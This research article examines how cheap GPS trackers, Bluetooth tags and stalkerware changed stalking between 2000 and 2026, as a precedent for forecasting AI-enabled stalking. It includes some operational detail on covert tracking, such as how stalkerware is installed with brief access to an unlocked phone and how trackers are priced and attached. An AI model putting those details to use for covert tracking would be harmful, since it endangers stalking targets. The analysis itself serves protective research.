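# What cheap tracking devices teach about forecasting AI-enabled stalking

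## Stalking, tracking tools and what makes tracking cheap

Stalking is a repeated pattern of unwanted contact, following or monitoring that causes fear, or would cause fear if the target knew of it. The target is the person followed or monitored without consent. Individual acts can look ordinary (a phone call, a car parked across the road, flowers at the door), and it is mostly the repetition that frightens people. VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025), which summarises a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that 22.5% of women and 9.7% of men in the United States have been stalked in their lifetimes. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2024) estimates that 20.2% of women and 8.7% of men in England and Wales have been stalked since the age of 16.

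Secretly following someone used to take a car and many free hours, or the money to hire somebody who had them. Over about twenty years, it came to take much less time and money. GPS trackers became consumer goods, followed by phone software that secretly monitors the phone's owner, and then by coin-sized tags such as Apple's AirTag, which went on sale in 2021. Whether these tools led to more stalking or only changed its methods is harder to determine than it seems, and the answer bears on what to expect from AI systems that can find and watch people.

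### Who stalks

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics surveyed about 105,000 people in the second half of 2019 and estimated that 3.4 million people, or 1.3% of residents aged 16 and over, had been stalked in the previous year (Office on Violence Against Women, 2022). Of these victims, 38% said the stalker was an acquaintance such as a friend, neighbour or colleague, 25% a current or former partner, 18% a stranger and 5% another relative. The remaining 14% could not say how they were connected to the stalker.

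Partners make up a larger share of stalkers in the CDC's data. Smith, Basile and Kresnow (2022) reported in *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* that 43% of women who had ever been stalked named a current or former partner and 19% named a stranger, though a woman could name more than one person. In England and Wales, the partner share was 21% in the year to March 2024. It is therefore safer to say that stalkers are usually partners or acquaintances than that they are usually exes. Strangers account for about a fifth or less in both American surveys.

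Stalking by partners does seem to be more thorough. In the 2019 survey, 35% of victims who reported both physical stalking and stalking with technology named a partner, compared with 11% of those who reported only physical stalking. Of the victims who reported both, 67% feared death or physical harm. Partners and ex-partners also tend to have things that a stranger lacks, such as a spare car key, the phone's passcode or a reason to visit.

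### How the tools deliver a location

A GPS tracker finds its position by satellite and sends it over a mobile network. The user buys the device, pays for the mobile connection (often by subscription), puts the tracker in something that travels with the target, usually a car, and follows it on a phone map. Setting one up takes about as much skill as setting up any other gadget. The position is precise and nearly live. *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026), a draft for the internet standards group working on tracker alerts, describes GPS trackers as more expensive and harder to get than Bluetooth trackers, but better on precision and speed.

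A Bluetooth tag has no satellite receiver or mobile connection and only broadcasts a short-range radio signal. When one of the millions of phones in the finding network comes within range, it detects the signal and reports its location, without its owner doing anything. The tag's owner then looks up the latest report. Because the phones supply the expensive parts of a tracker, the tag itself can be tiny and cheap. However, a tag in an empty place goes unreported until somebody walks by. Delano and colleagues note that in the Global South the tags remain mostly confined to affluent communities, because they need many phones nearby and are relatively expensive there, but that use could spread if prices fell. To track a person, the user needs little more than a bag, coat or car to put the tag in. AirTags also came with alerts intended to warn the target, which GPS trackers mostly lack.

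Stalkerware is software that someone installs on another person's phone or computer to monitor them in secret. Phones already work out their position for maps and weather. Stalkerware copies that position to a server, often along with messages and call records, and the stalker reads the data through an account. The target has no separate device to find, and the stalker doesn't have to power a tracker because the target charges the phone. The stalker typically needs a subscription and a short time alone with the unlocked phone.

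That last requirement is a serious barrier between strangers, but often not between partners. Delano and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Freed and colleagues of how abusers misuse technology, in which 72% of survivors said an abuser had forced or coerced them into sharing passwords, and 41% said an abuser who lived with them had gone through their device while they weren't looking. Because these people were all survivors of abuse, the percentages tell us little about stalking in general, but they suggest how low the barrier can be inside a controlling relationship.

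### The full cost of tracking

How hard it is to track somebody depends not only on money but also on skill, time, physical access to the target and the risk of being caught. Delano and colleagues grade people who misuse tags on similar lines, by technical expertise, closeness to the target and resources, which can mean money, helpers or a job with access to other people's data. Their scale of closeness runs from living with the target, through sharing custody of a child, to having no physical access. Time and risk also belong on the list because they made the old method of sitting in a parked car so difficult.

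| Method | Money | Skill | Time | Access | Risk of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following in person | Fuel, or an investigator's fee | Some | Hours a day | A place to start from | The target may look round |
| GPS tracker | Device and mobile plan | Little | Minutes | Car or bag | The target or a mechanic may find it |
| Bluetooth tag | Device | Little | Minutes | Car, bag or coat | The same, plus an alert on the target's phone |
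| Stalkerware | Subscription | Some | Minutes | The unlocked phone | A security scan may flag it |

If the price of a tracker drops from $300 to $30, the change matters more to a stalker who already has access to his target's car than to one who doesn't. For a man who has separated from his wife and still has a key to her car, money may well have been the last obstacle. A man fixated on a woman he knows only from her videos, who lives five hundred miles from her, would gain little even if the tag were free. He would first have to find her car, and anyone who can do that already knows much of what the tag would reveal.

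Stalkers do not always need direct access to the target, though. In one of the composite cases that Delano and colleagues built from field reports, a parent has left an abusive partner and moved two towns away. The two meet at a playground so that the parent can see the children. Two days later the ex-partner is at the new front door, because a tag had travelled there with a child. In another of their cases, a stranger gets into the online account for the target's own tag and needs no physical access.

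The police add less to a stalker's risk of being caught than one might hope. Only 29% of victims in the 2019 survey reported the stalking to them, and a third of those who did not thought the police could do nothing to help. For many stalkers, the risk that matters is presumably discovery by the target, which alerts make more likely.

### What a fall in cost can do

When tracking gets cheaper, people who already stalk may switch tools. A man who used to drive past his target's house, for example, might now check an app. Under this method substitution, the number of targets stays the same, but a larger share of them have a tracker in their car.

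New entrants are people who would not have stalked when it was harder, but do now that it is easier. It seems plausible that such people exist, because checking a location on a map is easier to excuse, even to oneself, than sitting outside somebody's house at night. A jealous partner might do the former without ever considering the latter. If there are many new entrants, the total number of targets rises, and some of the new cases should look milder than the old ones, at least at first.

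The remaining possibility is that the same people monitor the same targets more closely or for longer. A count of victims would not show this, because a woman followed once a month and a woman watched all day each add one to the total. The 2019 survey has a hint of the effect. A quarter of victims stalked both physically and with technology reported between 11 and 50 incidents, compared with 7% of those stalked only physically. But the causation could easily run the other way, with the most persistent stalkers using every tool they can get.

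Method substitution can still harm targets, because a tracker can give a stalker more information than the method it replaced. An abuser who tracks his partner's location can see that she went to the police station or a domestic violence agency, which he would rarely have learned by driving past the house. If trackers mostly brought in new stalkers, making them harder to misuse should reduce stalking. If they mostly replaced other methods, the same measure would send some stalkers back to what they did before, with less information, which may still help the target a good deal.

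### What each kind of count misses

Evidence comes from victim surveys, police and court records, and security companies' counts of stalkerware detections. Each source has large gaps.

Surveys are the only source that reaches people who never told the authorities, but their results depend heavily on method. For 2016 the Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated 3.8 million victims in the past year. Smith and colleagues reported estimates of 8.6 million women and 4.8 million men from the CDC's survey (NISVS) at about the same time, roughly three and a half times as many in total. The two surveys used different definitions and samples, and the CDC's telephone survey had a response rate of only 7.6%, compared with a combined rate of about 52% for the Bureau's 2019 survey. When the CDC later moved its survey from the telephone to an online questionnaire, the share of women who reported ever being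 stalked fell from 31.2% to 22.5%. A lifetime figure can't really drop that far in seven years, and the CDC's *NISVS Frequently Asked Questions* advises against comparing the new figures with the old.

Surveys undercount stalking when victims are ashamed or afraid that someone at home will overhear, a fear that is most likely when the stalker lives there. Surveys can also overcount. When Cantor, Giambo and colleagues tested new questions for the Bureau (*Testing Questions to Measure Cybercrimes on Three Supplements*, 2026), far more people than expected reported an online crime. Follow-up interviews showed that many had counted telemarketing and spam.

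The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supplemental Victimization Survey (SVS)*, the main American survey devoted to stalking, ran in 2006, 2016 and 2019, so its latest figures predate the AirTag. Its question on tracking also groups GPS devices with phone apps, so even an accurate answer would not show which was used.

Police records exist for every year, but they largely measure police work. In England and Wales the police recorded 2,885 stalking offences in the year to March 2015 and 129,076 in the year to March 2024, about 45 times as many, while the national victim survey was roughly flat. ONS attributes the rise to better recording, changes in the counting rules and victims' greater willingness to come forward. In its latest bulletin, ONS reports 143,704 recorded offences for the year to March 2026, against around 1.4 million victims in the most recent survey estimate, and warns that the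 police figures are a poor guide to trends. Court records cover even fewer cases, but they often describe the tool and how the stalker used it, which surveys seldom do. Official statistics also don't reliably identify offences involving tags. Hanson and Finklea (2022), in *Stalking Concerns Raised by Bluetooth Tracking Technologies*, a briefing for the US Congress, found no comprehensive data on the use of tags in crime.

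Security-software detections are counts of the known stalkerware apps that antivirus companies find when they scan customers' phones. These counts are available quickly and show which app was found, but they leave out hardware trackers, people who do not use that company's software, and apps the scanner does not recognise. They also rise when the company gains customers or widens its definition of stalkerware.

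Every source misses covert tracking that succeeds, because targets can't report tracking they don't know about. Often the target knows about the stalking but not how the stalker keeps finding them, so a survey records the victim but misses the tracker. This biases comparisons between tools. A tag that sets off an alert is more likely to end up in a police report than a silent GPS tracker, so the records will make tags look worse relative to the alternatives than they are. Better alerts can also increase reports while the amount of tracking stays the same or falls.

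### AI-enabled stalking and the case for a precedent

AI-enabled stalking is stalking in which an AI system does a substantial part of the finding, watching, planning or contacting. A stalker who only uses a chatbot to fix the spelling in a threatening letter falls outside this definition. People worry more about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for example by searching, browsing and checking back later. Someone could in principle ask an agent to find a person and keep watching them.

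Direct evidence about how often AI-enabled stalking happens is scarce, and it will have all the blind spots described above. Trackers are the natural comparison for a forecaster because they developed in a similar way. A capability that once required a professional or a great deal of patience became a mass-market product with mostly innocent uses, and makers added much of the protection after complaints had started. Forecasters can also check their predictions against about two decades of records on trackers.

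Cheap trackers are least useful as a precedent for AI when it comes to access to the target. They reduced the money, skill and time needed for tracking, but a stalker still had to reach the target's car, bag or phone. An AI system that searches for people would make it easier to find the target in the first place, which would help a stalker hundreds of miles away. Trackers are therefore a better guide to how ex-partners, who often have that access, will use AI than to how strangers will. Victim surveys can't fill this gap because they don't count people who would have stalked someone if it had been easier.

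## GPS trackers become a cheap consumer product, 2000 to 2020

In 2000, GPS trackers were mostly used by companies, which put them in delivery trucks and rental cars. By 2020, anyone could order one online for about $26 and have it the next day. The men in the earliest documented stalking cases were estranged husbands and ex-boyfriends, who already had a way to get to the target's car.

### The first prosecutions

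According to Popular Science's *Every Step You Take . . . Every Move You Make*, the first documented GPS stalker in the United States was Robert Sullivan, a maintenance worker at a Colorado factory. After his wife filed for divorce, he ordered a GPS logger he had seen advertised online. A logger stores a car's route and stops, which its owner can later read on a computer. Sullivan had their teenage sons install it while she was at his house discussing the divorce. In early 2000, he began asking why she had spent 30 minutes at a particular place. She started watching her mirror, varying her routes and shopping at a different grocery store. These precautions made sense against someone following her by car, but they did not stop the logger from recording her movements. When she moved to a new home, he was at the door within about half an hour.

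Sullivan told a police officer about the device, insisting that it was legal because he owned the car. A judge convicted him of stalking. On appeal he argued that he had never placed his wife "under surveillance", as the statute required, because he found out where she had been only after he retrieved the data. The Colorado Court of Appeals rejected this argument in *People v. Sullivan* (2002), reasoning that the logger had recorded her movements as they happened, so he did not need to be there. The court left in place his sentence of four years' intensive supervised probation.

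The next known case involved a live tracker. Police in Kenosha, Wisconsin, said that Paul Seidler had put one in his ex-girlfriend's car in 2002, and it texted her position to his phone. He would pull up next to her at stoplights. She grew suspicious when he appeared while she was on a date at a bar she had never visited before. When CBS News' *Stalker Victims Should Check For GPS* covered the case in February 2003, Seidler had pleaded not guilty and was awaiting trial. The company that made his tracker had sold GPS systems to about ten police departments in the previous year, and the Kenosha police were buying one.

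In August 2004, police in Glendale, California, arrested Ara Gabrielyan. They said he had tracked his ex-girlfriend with a mobile phone attached to her car and turned up at a bookstore, an airport and dozens of other places. A police lieutenant told reporters this was "stalking of the 21st century", according to Fox News' *Man Accused of Stalking Ex-Girlfriend With GPS*. Gabrielyan pleaded no contest and received 16 months in prison, according to HITB's *Californian gets 16 months for stalking by GPS* (2005).

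Advocates expected much more of this. Cindy Southworth of the National Network to End Domestic Violence, which represents American domestic violence groups, told reporters in 2003 that GPS was the most dangerous technology stalkers had yet misused. She thought advancing technology would make it "almost impossible for victims to flee". Tracy Bahm, who directed the Stalking Resource Center in Washington, expected stalkers to find new ways to harass people as technology changed, and her centre advised states to word their stalking laws broadly enough to cover devices that did not yet exist. Bahm's expectation is close to method substitution, while Southworth predicted something worse, that people already being stalked would lose their means of escape. Neither gave a number that anyone could check later. In early 2003 the centre knew of only one GPS case besides Seidler's.

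### What a tracker cost

The table lists retail prices for live trackers. The last column shows the cost per hour over 28 days (672 hours), counting the device and, where the fee is known, one month's service.

| Date | Device | Price | Service fee | Cost per hour, first 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | Car tracker for parents of teenage drivers | From $995 | Not given | At least $1.48 |
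| October 2009 | Child tracker at Best Buy | $99.99 | Monthly, amount not given | At least $0.15 |
| January 2011 | Garmin GTU 10 | $199.99 | First year included | $0.30 |
| January 2012 | Trackers sold online | From $300 | About $20 a month | $0.48 |
| July 2020 | Tracki, Amazon's best seller | $25.88 | About 65 cents a day | $0.07 |

The 2004 price comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Teen driver, meet Big Brother*. It was not unusual for the time, as Popular Science found a Cincinnati dealer selling a logger for $495 and a live tracker for $1,199. Best Buy was selling tiny trackers for children by 2009, and the security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *Best Buy Sells Surveillance Tracker* (2009) that people other than parents could presumably use them too. The Garmin's price comes from the Los Angeles Times (2011), the 2012 prices from Eckholm (2012), *Private Snoops Find GPS Trail Legal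 to Follow*, and the 2020 prices from Murray (2020), *World's Smallest GPS Trackers & More*. US consumer prices rose by a little over a third between 2004 and 2020, so the $995 tracker cost roughly $1,360 in 2020 dollars. After inflation, the lowest entry price for live tracking fell by about 98%.

These are different products, and the decline was not smooth. The Garmin cost less in 2011 than the trackers Eckholm described a year later, perhaps because its rechargeable battery made it a poor choice for long covert use. The monthly fee hardly changed between 2012 and 2020. A year of tracking with the 2020 best seller cost about $263 on the monthly plan, more than the Garmin with its free first year. But the price of starting fell sharply. Tracking a partner for a few weeks cost over $300 in 2012 and about $45 in 2020. Spytec, a seller of trackers, has since begun giving the hardware away and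 charging $22.95 to $34.95 a month for the service.

Sales grew too, although the figures come from people with a commercial interest. Eckholm's *A Spy-Gear Arms Race Transforms Modern Divorce* (2012) cited experts who thought private individuals in the United States might already be buying more than 100,000 trackers a year. One maker, LandAirSea, said it had sold about 15,000 so far that year, more than in all of 2011. Many buyers had ordinary reasons, such as monitoring a teenager who drove too fast or finding a father with dementia who got lost.

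Some buyers used GPS trackers instead of hiring a private investigator. One New Jersey investigator told Eckholm that his infidelity business was shrinking because so many suspicious spouses now did their own spying. Those who still preferred to hire somebody had little trouble. For *GPS Tracking, USA*, Gallagher (2012) posed as a suspicious wife and asked 20 investigators in states with the strictest GPS tracking laws for a quote to track her husband's car for two weeks. Sixteen replied, and only one refused on legal grounds, though most wanted her name on the car's title.

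It is much harder to tell whether cheap trackers also led more people to stalk. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that fewer people were stalked in 2019 than in 2016, even though trackers were cheap and easy to buy. This is evidence against a large increase in the number of stalkers, but stalkers may still have monitored the same victims more closely.

### What an hour of following costs

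The most careful estimates of what tracking costs concern the police. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court ruled on a case in which officers had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days without a valid warrant. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because long surveillance took a large team and was therefore rare. Alito gave no cost figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates them.

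They imagined federal agents secretly following a vehicle around the clock through a city and its suburbs. They counted only the cost of getting the location, not of analysing it, and excluded equipment because an agency spreads its cost over many cases. Most of the remaining cost is labour. An FBI agent of average experience cost about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits for some 2,600 working hours, or about $50 an hour.

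| Method | What the estimate covers | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | Pay | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot | Pay | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car | Two agents and running costs | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five cars | One agent each and running costs | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper | One car, two agents and fitting | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | Fitting, removal and a monthly fee | $0.36 | $240 |
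| Phone location from the carrier | The carrier's fees | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

The teams have five agents because a single follower is easy to notice and easy to lose. A team can assign one agent to each direction the target might take and send a spare ahead, so the agents can take turns following. Bankston and Soltani estimate that a car costs about $5 an hour to run, assuming the target drives a quarter of the time. With a beeper, the radio transmitter that police used before GPS, one car can follow from a few miles back, but it still needs two agents.

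A GPS device needs agents only to wire it into the car and later remove it. Bankston and Soltani allowed an hour for each job, with a second agent keeping watch, which makes four agent-hours, or $200. A monthly service fee of about $40 brings the total to $240, so the hourly cost is $10 for a single day and 36 cents over four weeks. The five-car team costs about 770 times as much per hour as the four-week GPS rate. For phone tracking, they used the prices that carriers charged law enforcement in 2009. Sprint's flat $30 a month works out to 4 cents an hour over a full month, while T-Mobile's $100 a day is $4.17 an hour no matter how long the tracking lasts.

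Based on these numbers, they proposed that judges should find that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of surveillance to a tenth or less. They conceded that a factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary. The 770-fold ratio also compares GPS with an operation that hardly anyone would have mounted for an ordinary suspect, though Alito was making roughly the same point.

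Most of the assumptions change for a private buyer. He is buying a tracker for one target, so the price of the device counts, but he pays nobody a salary. He also doesn't need four hours to attach it, since a Los Angeles investigator told Eckholm that attaching a battery-powered tracker took ten minutes. At Murray's 2020 prices, the device and a month's service cost about $45, or 7 cents an hour over four weeks. Using it for only one day would cost $1.89 an hour. Adding an hour of his own time at the FBI agent's rate raises the four-week figure to 14 cents, still less than half of what Bankston and Soltani calculated for the police without counting the device.

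A stalker who follows someone in his own car has no team to pay, so the tracker's 7 cents an hour should not be compared with $275. He spends his evenings and some fuel. If he follows her for two hours a day for four weeks, he watches for 56 hours and, at $5 an hour, spends about $280 on running costs. A $45 tracker covers all 672 hours of those four weeks. It saves him a modest amount of money, but the bigger change is that he can now track the other 616 hours, including those when he is at work or asleep. Closer monitoring by people who already stalk is therefore the most predictable effect of cheap GPS. This calculation leaves out getting access to the victim's car, which was about as hard for a stranger in 2020 as in 2000.

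### The Australian practitioner survey

In November 2020 WESNET, a national network of women's services in Australia, announced a 244.8% increase since 2015 in practitioners reporting that abusers tracked victims by GPS (WESNET, 2020). The figure comes from *Second National Survey of Technology Abuse and Domestic Violence in Australia* (Woodlock, Bentley et al., 2020), which also describes it as an increase in the number of victims tracked, though the survey cannot support that claim.

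Woodlock and colleagues analysed an online questionnaire completed by 442 people who work with victims, mostly staff of domestic violence services, and not by victims themselves. WESNET recruited them through its members, partner agencies, newsletters and social media, and they responded between May and August 2020. For each tactic, respondents marked whether they saw it all the time, often, sometimes, rarely or never. The share who saw women tracked with GPS apps or devices "all the time" rose from 8.1% (32 respondents) in 2015 to 28% (123 respondents) in 2020, an increase of 244.8%. The share who answered either "all the time" or "often" slightly more than doubled, from 29% to about 66%.

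A prevalence rate is the share of a defined population that has been tracked. The survey instead reports the share of practitioners who chose answers such as "all the time", which has no fixed meaning. A worker who hears of two tracked clients a month might tick "sometimes" one year and "often" a few years later, after training on what to ask. Two colleagues may both be thinking of the same woman, and the survey misses women who never seek help.

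The respondents had also changed. Domestic violence services employed 53% of them in 2015 and 82% in 2020, and the share for whom this work was their main role rose from about 60% to 88%. The 2020 survey also took place during Australia's first wave of COVID-19, when many women were shut in with their abusers. These changes could have affected the answers substantially. The share of practitioners who constantly saw abusers phone women to check where they were rose from 24% to 44%. Cheaper tracking can't explain that rise, and phoning was nothing new. However, the share who constantly saw verbal abuse by phone barely changed, from 45% to 49%, so the 2020 respondents did not report large increases in everything. Practitioners probably did see more GPS tracking in 2020, but the 244.8% figure doesn't show how much more.

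Most of the increase seems to have come from phones. In surveys by Woodlock and colleagues, 4.8% of practitioners saw stand-alone GPS devices "all the time" in 2015 and 5.1% did in 2020, though the share who saw them "often" doubled to 21%. For GPS tracking through smartphone apps, "all the time" rose from 7% to 16% and "often" from 26% to 46%. One respondent said that she did not see many GPS devices but definitely saw apps, which women had to allow or seem to have something to hide. An abuser who can insist on an app does not need to buy a $26 tracker or hide the tracking.

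### What was missing in 2020

A tracker under a car gave its target no warning, and the advice to people who suspected one barely changed between 2003 and 2020. In 2003 Southworth told victims to look under the hood now and then. In 2020 Murray, whose firm searches for surveillance devices, recommended a $12 inspection mirror, then a car dealership, then a professional search, and warned that people who searched for themselves usually found nothing. Phones could not help much, because a GPS tracker that reports over the mobile network need not send the Bluetooth signal that Apple and Google's later alerts depend on.

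Sellers had no general duty to ask who was buying. The Cincinnati dealer told Popular Science that he was not liable for how customers used his products. Brad Borst, the owner of a Colorado tracker company, compared the trade to selling firearms, saying "you don't ask what they are going to use it for". Lawmakers focused on the person doing the tracking. When Eckholm wrote in 2012, California and Texas banned many uses of trackers without consent. In most states, however, lawyers and investigators generally considered it legal for co-owners to track a car, and many estranged husbands were co-owners of their wives' cars. New York later passed Jackie's Law, named after Jacqueline Wisniewski, whose ex-boyfriend tracked her by GPS and killed her in 2012 (*Separating Stalkers from Tracking*).

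The lack of controls on tracker sales continued after 2020. The NSW Crime Commission's *Project Hakea* (2024), an Australian investigation that examined thousands of tracker sales, found that retailers in New South Wales needed no licence and did not have to collect accurate customer details or record each device's identifying number. In one case, investigators had a tracker that criminals had used in a public shooting but could not trace it to a shop or a buyer. The Commission recommended that the government require sellers to record this information and that it restrict the sale of trackers without anti-stalking features.

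## Stalkerware and the attempts to suppress it, 2010 to 2026

Sellers of stalkerware have faced much more pressure than sellers of GPS trackers. Since 2014, US prosecutors have won convictions against two stalkerware sellers, and a regulator has banned a third from the business. Google has barred stalkerware from its app store, and antivirus companies have begun to flag it. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, publishes a yearly count of its customers with stalkerware on their phones, which is the closest thing to a public record of how stalkerware use has changed. The count fell from about 67,500 in 2019 to 31,031 in 2023, but this is only weak evidence that the pressure reduced stalkerware use.

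### What the buyer gets

Most sellers run their own websites and charge by subscription. In *The State of Stalkerware in 2019*, the Coalition Against Stalkerware, an alliance of security companies and groups that help abuse victims, reported prices as low as $7 a month. Over four weeks that comes to about one cent an hour, compared with seven cents for the cheap GPS tracker of 2020. Some apps are free, and more expensive plans usually copy more data from the phone.

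Sellers typically describe the software as a tool for monitoring children or employees, or for recovering a stolen phone. Many competing brands are the same product under different names. According to Kaspersky's *The state of stalkerware in 2020*, the maker of that year's most common app rented out its software and servers, so anyone could rename the app and sell it as their own.

*Thwart Me If You Can* (Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) examined what these apps collect. It searched the code of 8,421 Android stalkerware samples, which the Coalition had gathered up to December 2022, for the permissions and system functions that each kind of monitoring requires.

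| What the app can collect | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| Location | 91% |
| Text messages | 70% |
| Call logs | 54% |
| Screenshots | 43% |
| Calendar entries | 42% |
| Photos taken with the phone's camera | 35% |
| Recordings of calls | 29% |
| Keystrokes | 7% |

About 12% could also report when the phone entered or left an area the stalker chose. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that an abuser could draw such an area around a shelter. The percentages are shares of software samples, not of victims. Many samples were versions of the same app, and some apps have far more users than others. Still, location tracking is clearly the core of the product.

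The stalker usually needs the unlocked phone because, as Kaspersky notes, stalkerware does not spread through spam or malicious links as other harmful software does. Installation takes a few minutes, during which Android asks whoever is holding the phone to approve access to its location, messages and so on. These requests are meant to protect the phone's owner, but here the stalker answers them. Stalkerware is rarer on iPhones because Apple restricts what people can install. An abuser can also give the target a phone with the software already installed.

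Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2023* reports a January 2024 survey of 21,000 people in 21 countries. Of these, 52% had full access to their partner's phone, and 12% admitted installing stalkerware or changing settings on a partner's phone.

### Dual-use apps

An abuser with access to a partner's phone may not need stalkerware. In *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues searched the web and app stores for software that an abuser could use to monitor a partner, and used machine learning to help sort the results. They found several hundred such apps. Dozens were overt spyware, but most were dual-use apps, which have a legitimate purpose, such as finding a lost phone or keeping track of a child, but can also be used to spy on a partner. Some of their developers encouraged this use through advertisements, blogs and customer support.

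Every antivirus and anti-spyware tool that Chatterjee and colleagues examined failed to identify dual-use apps as a threat. This is hard to fix because a location-sharing app works the same way whether the phone's owner chose it or a partner installed it secretly. A scanner can inspect the app's code but can't determine whether the owner consented. If it flagged every such app, most of its warnings would be about software people had installed themselves.

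*A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 51,000 apps from Google's store, covering 15 languages and 27 countries. Later papers give different counts of the dual-use apps among them. Jadhav and colleagues cite 854, while *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025), a comparison of parental-control apps, gives 3,988. Even the smaller number is more than four times the 195 stalkerware apps Kaspersky detected in 2023.

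Abusers can do much of their monitoring without installing another app. *A Stalker's Paradise*, a qualitative study with 89 participants by Freed, Palmer and colleagues, found that many of the methods abusers used were technically unsophisticated. Staff who work with violent men told Kaspersky much the same for *The state of stalkerware in 2021*. Elena Gajotto, of the Italian group Una Casa per l'Uomo, said it was so easy to follow someone through their Google account that "you don't really need to use stalkerware". In a French study that Kaspersky cited in its 2020 report, 21% of victims of partner violence had experienced stalkerware, but 69% felt that their partner had secretly accessed personal information on their phone. The second figure records what victims felt, which is weaker evidence than a detected app, but the gap is large.

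### What Kaspersky's counts can show

Each year, Kaspersky counts the customers whose phones its software found stalkerware on. It counts each customer once, no matter how many warnings the software raises.

| Year | Worldwide | Russia | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40,386 | | | |
| 2019 | 67,500 | about 15,800 | about 3,800 | about 2,100 |
| 2020 | 53,870 | 12,389 | 4,745 | 1,547 |
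| 2021 | 32,694 | 7,541 | 2,319 | 1,012 |
| 2022 | 29,312 | 8,281 | 1,295 | 736 |
| 2023 | 31,031 | 9,890 | 799 | 577 |
| 2024 and 2025 | over 34,000 | | | |

The 2019 country figures are calculated from percentages the Coalition published. The 2022 figures come from Kaspersky's *The state of stalkerware in 2022*, and the last row comes from its *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don't recognize it* (2026).

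Halving that last figure is not a reliable way to get a yearly rate, because the data may cover much less than two years. Digital Terminal's *India Records Highest Tech-Enabled Abuse Burden in APAC, Says Kaspersky* gives the Indian part of the count as 2,148 phones in 2024 and only 264 in "early 2025". If other countries followed the Indian pattern, 2024 alone accounted for about 31,000 users, almost exactly the 2023 level.

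Better detection could be one reason for the rise to the 2019 peak, as the Coalition acknowledged. In April 2019, Kaspersky introduced a special warning for stalkerware, and the number of affected users rose from 4,315 in March to 7,075 in April. The fall to 2023 is 54% measured from 2019 but 23% measured from 2018, although the weaker detection of 2018 probably missed some cases.

Kaspersky attributed the 39% drop in its count between 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, since abusers who had their partners at home all day had less reason to track them. But according to the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Coalition Members publish major reports on the state of stalkerware in 2020*, Avast, another antivirus company, found a 55% increase in stalkerware after the pandemic began and argued that being at home gave abusers more access to their partners' phones. Malwarebytes, a third company, reported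 that detections of monitoring apps rose by 565% between January and December 2020. These companies have different customers and definitions, so their results can all be accurate, but no single company's count shows the overall trend. Kaspersky's explanation also doesn't account for why its count did not recover when people started going out again.

The customer base could also have changed. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western customers had an obvious reason to leave Kaspersky, a Russian company. The country figures fit this fairly well: from 2021 to 2023, the American count fell by 66% and the German count by 43%, while the Russian count rose by 31%. In 2024 the US government banned sales of Kaspersky's software. Without the number of phones scanned in each country, it is impossible to tell how much of the American decline is a real fall in stalkerware.

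But departing Western customers can't explain the earlier and larger drop between 2020 and 2021, when the Russian count fell by 39%, the same as the worldwide count. A narrower definition may have contributed. Kaspersky said in its 2021 report that it had applied only the Coalition's criteria for stalkerware, a condition it did not mention in its 2020 report.

Evasion seems a weaker explanation, at least for the well-known apps. In a 2025 test by the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, Kaspersky's product detected 16 of 17 popular stalkerware apps. Evasion would have to come mainly from obscure apps, or from stalkers who disable the security software, which removes the phone from the count.

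The remaining possibility is that abusers moved to built-in location sharing and other tools. Practitioners believe this happened, and in Woodlock and colleagues' Australian surveys, phone apps accounted for most of the growth in reported GPS tracking. Kaspersky's own surveys give some support for stability after 2021. That year, 14% of respondents said a partner had installed an app or changed settings on their phone, compared with 13% in the survey published with the 2023 figures. These answers don't depend on who uses Kaspersky's software. However, the first survey was in November 2021, after the big drop, so it can't show what abusers did instead.

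Detected stalkerware probably really did decline around 2020 and 2021 and then stayed roughly level worldwide, though changes in definition make the size of the decline uncertain. The counts are very weak evidence of whether abusers tracked fewer people.

### App stores and Android's permissions

In October 2020 Google's new store rules explicitly prohibited stalkerware. The timing fits the 39% drop Kaspersky recorded the following year, but the Coalition had already reported in 2019 that the vast majority of stalkerware was not in official app stores. The ban may have made the trade look less respectable, and downloading an app from outside the store takes a few more steps and can leave traces in the phone's settings. But the ban could not remove the main sales channel, which was sellers' own websites, and it left apps sold for other purposes in the store. Kaspersky found stalkerware there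 in 2020 that its maker advertised as an anti-theft app.

Google also tightened Android. Successive versions limited what apps can do in the background and required separate permission for sensitive data, such as call records. Jadhav and colleagues found little evidence that this had disabled stalkerware. Of the 335 samples built for Android 11 or later, 136 (41%) could still log calls, compared with 54% of all samples. The restrictions may have had some effect, but the mix of apps had also changed. Sellers mainly responded with longer instructions for the person installing the app.

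This result follows from the few minutes that the person installing the app has with the unlocked phone. A permission request stops an app that acts against the wishes of whoever is holding the phone, but does little when that person wants the app to work. Jadhav and colleagues finished their study before Android 14, which restricts apps from outside the store more tightly, and they expected those changes to have a significant impact.

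### Antivirus warnings

An advantage of antivirus software is that the target can install it herself. For *Stalkerware Test 2025* (2025), the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives worked with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. They bought the most expensive plan for each of 17 popular stalkerware apps and installed the apps one at a time on an Android 15 phone, following the sellers' instructions, including advice to hide the app. Then they scanned the phone with 13 security products.

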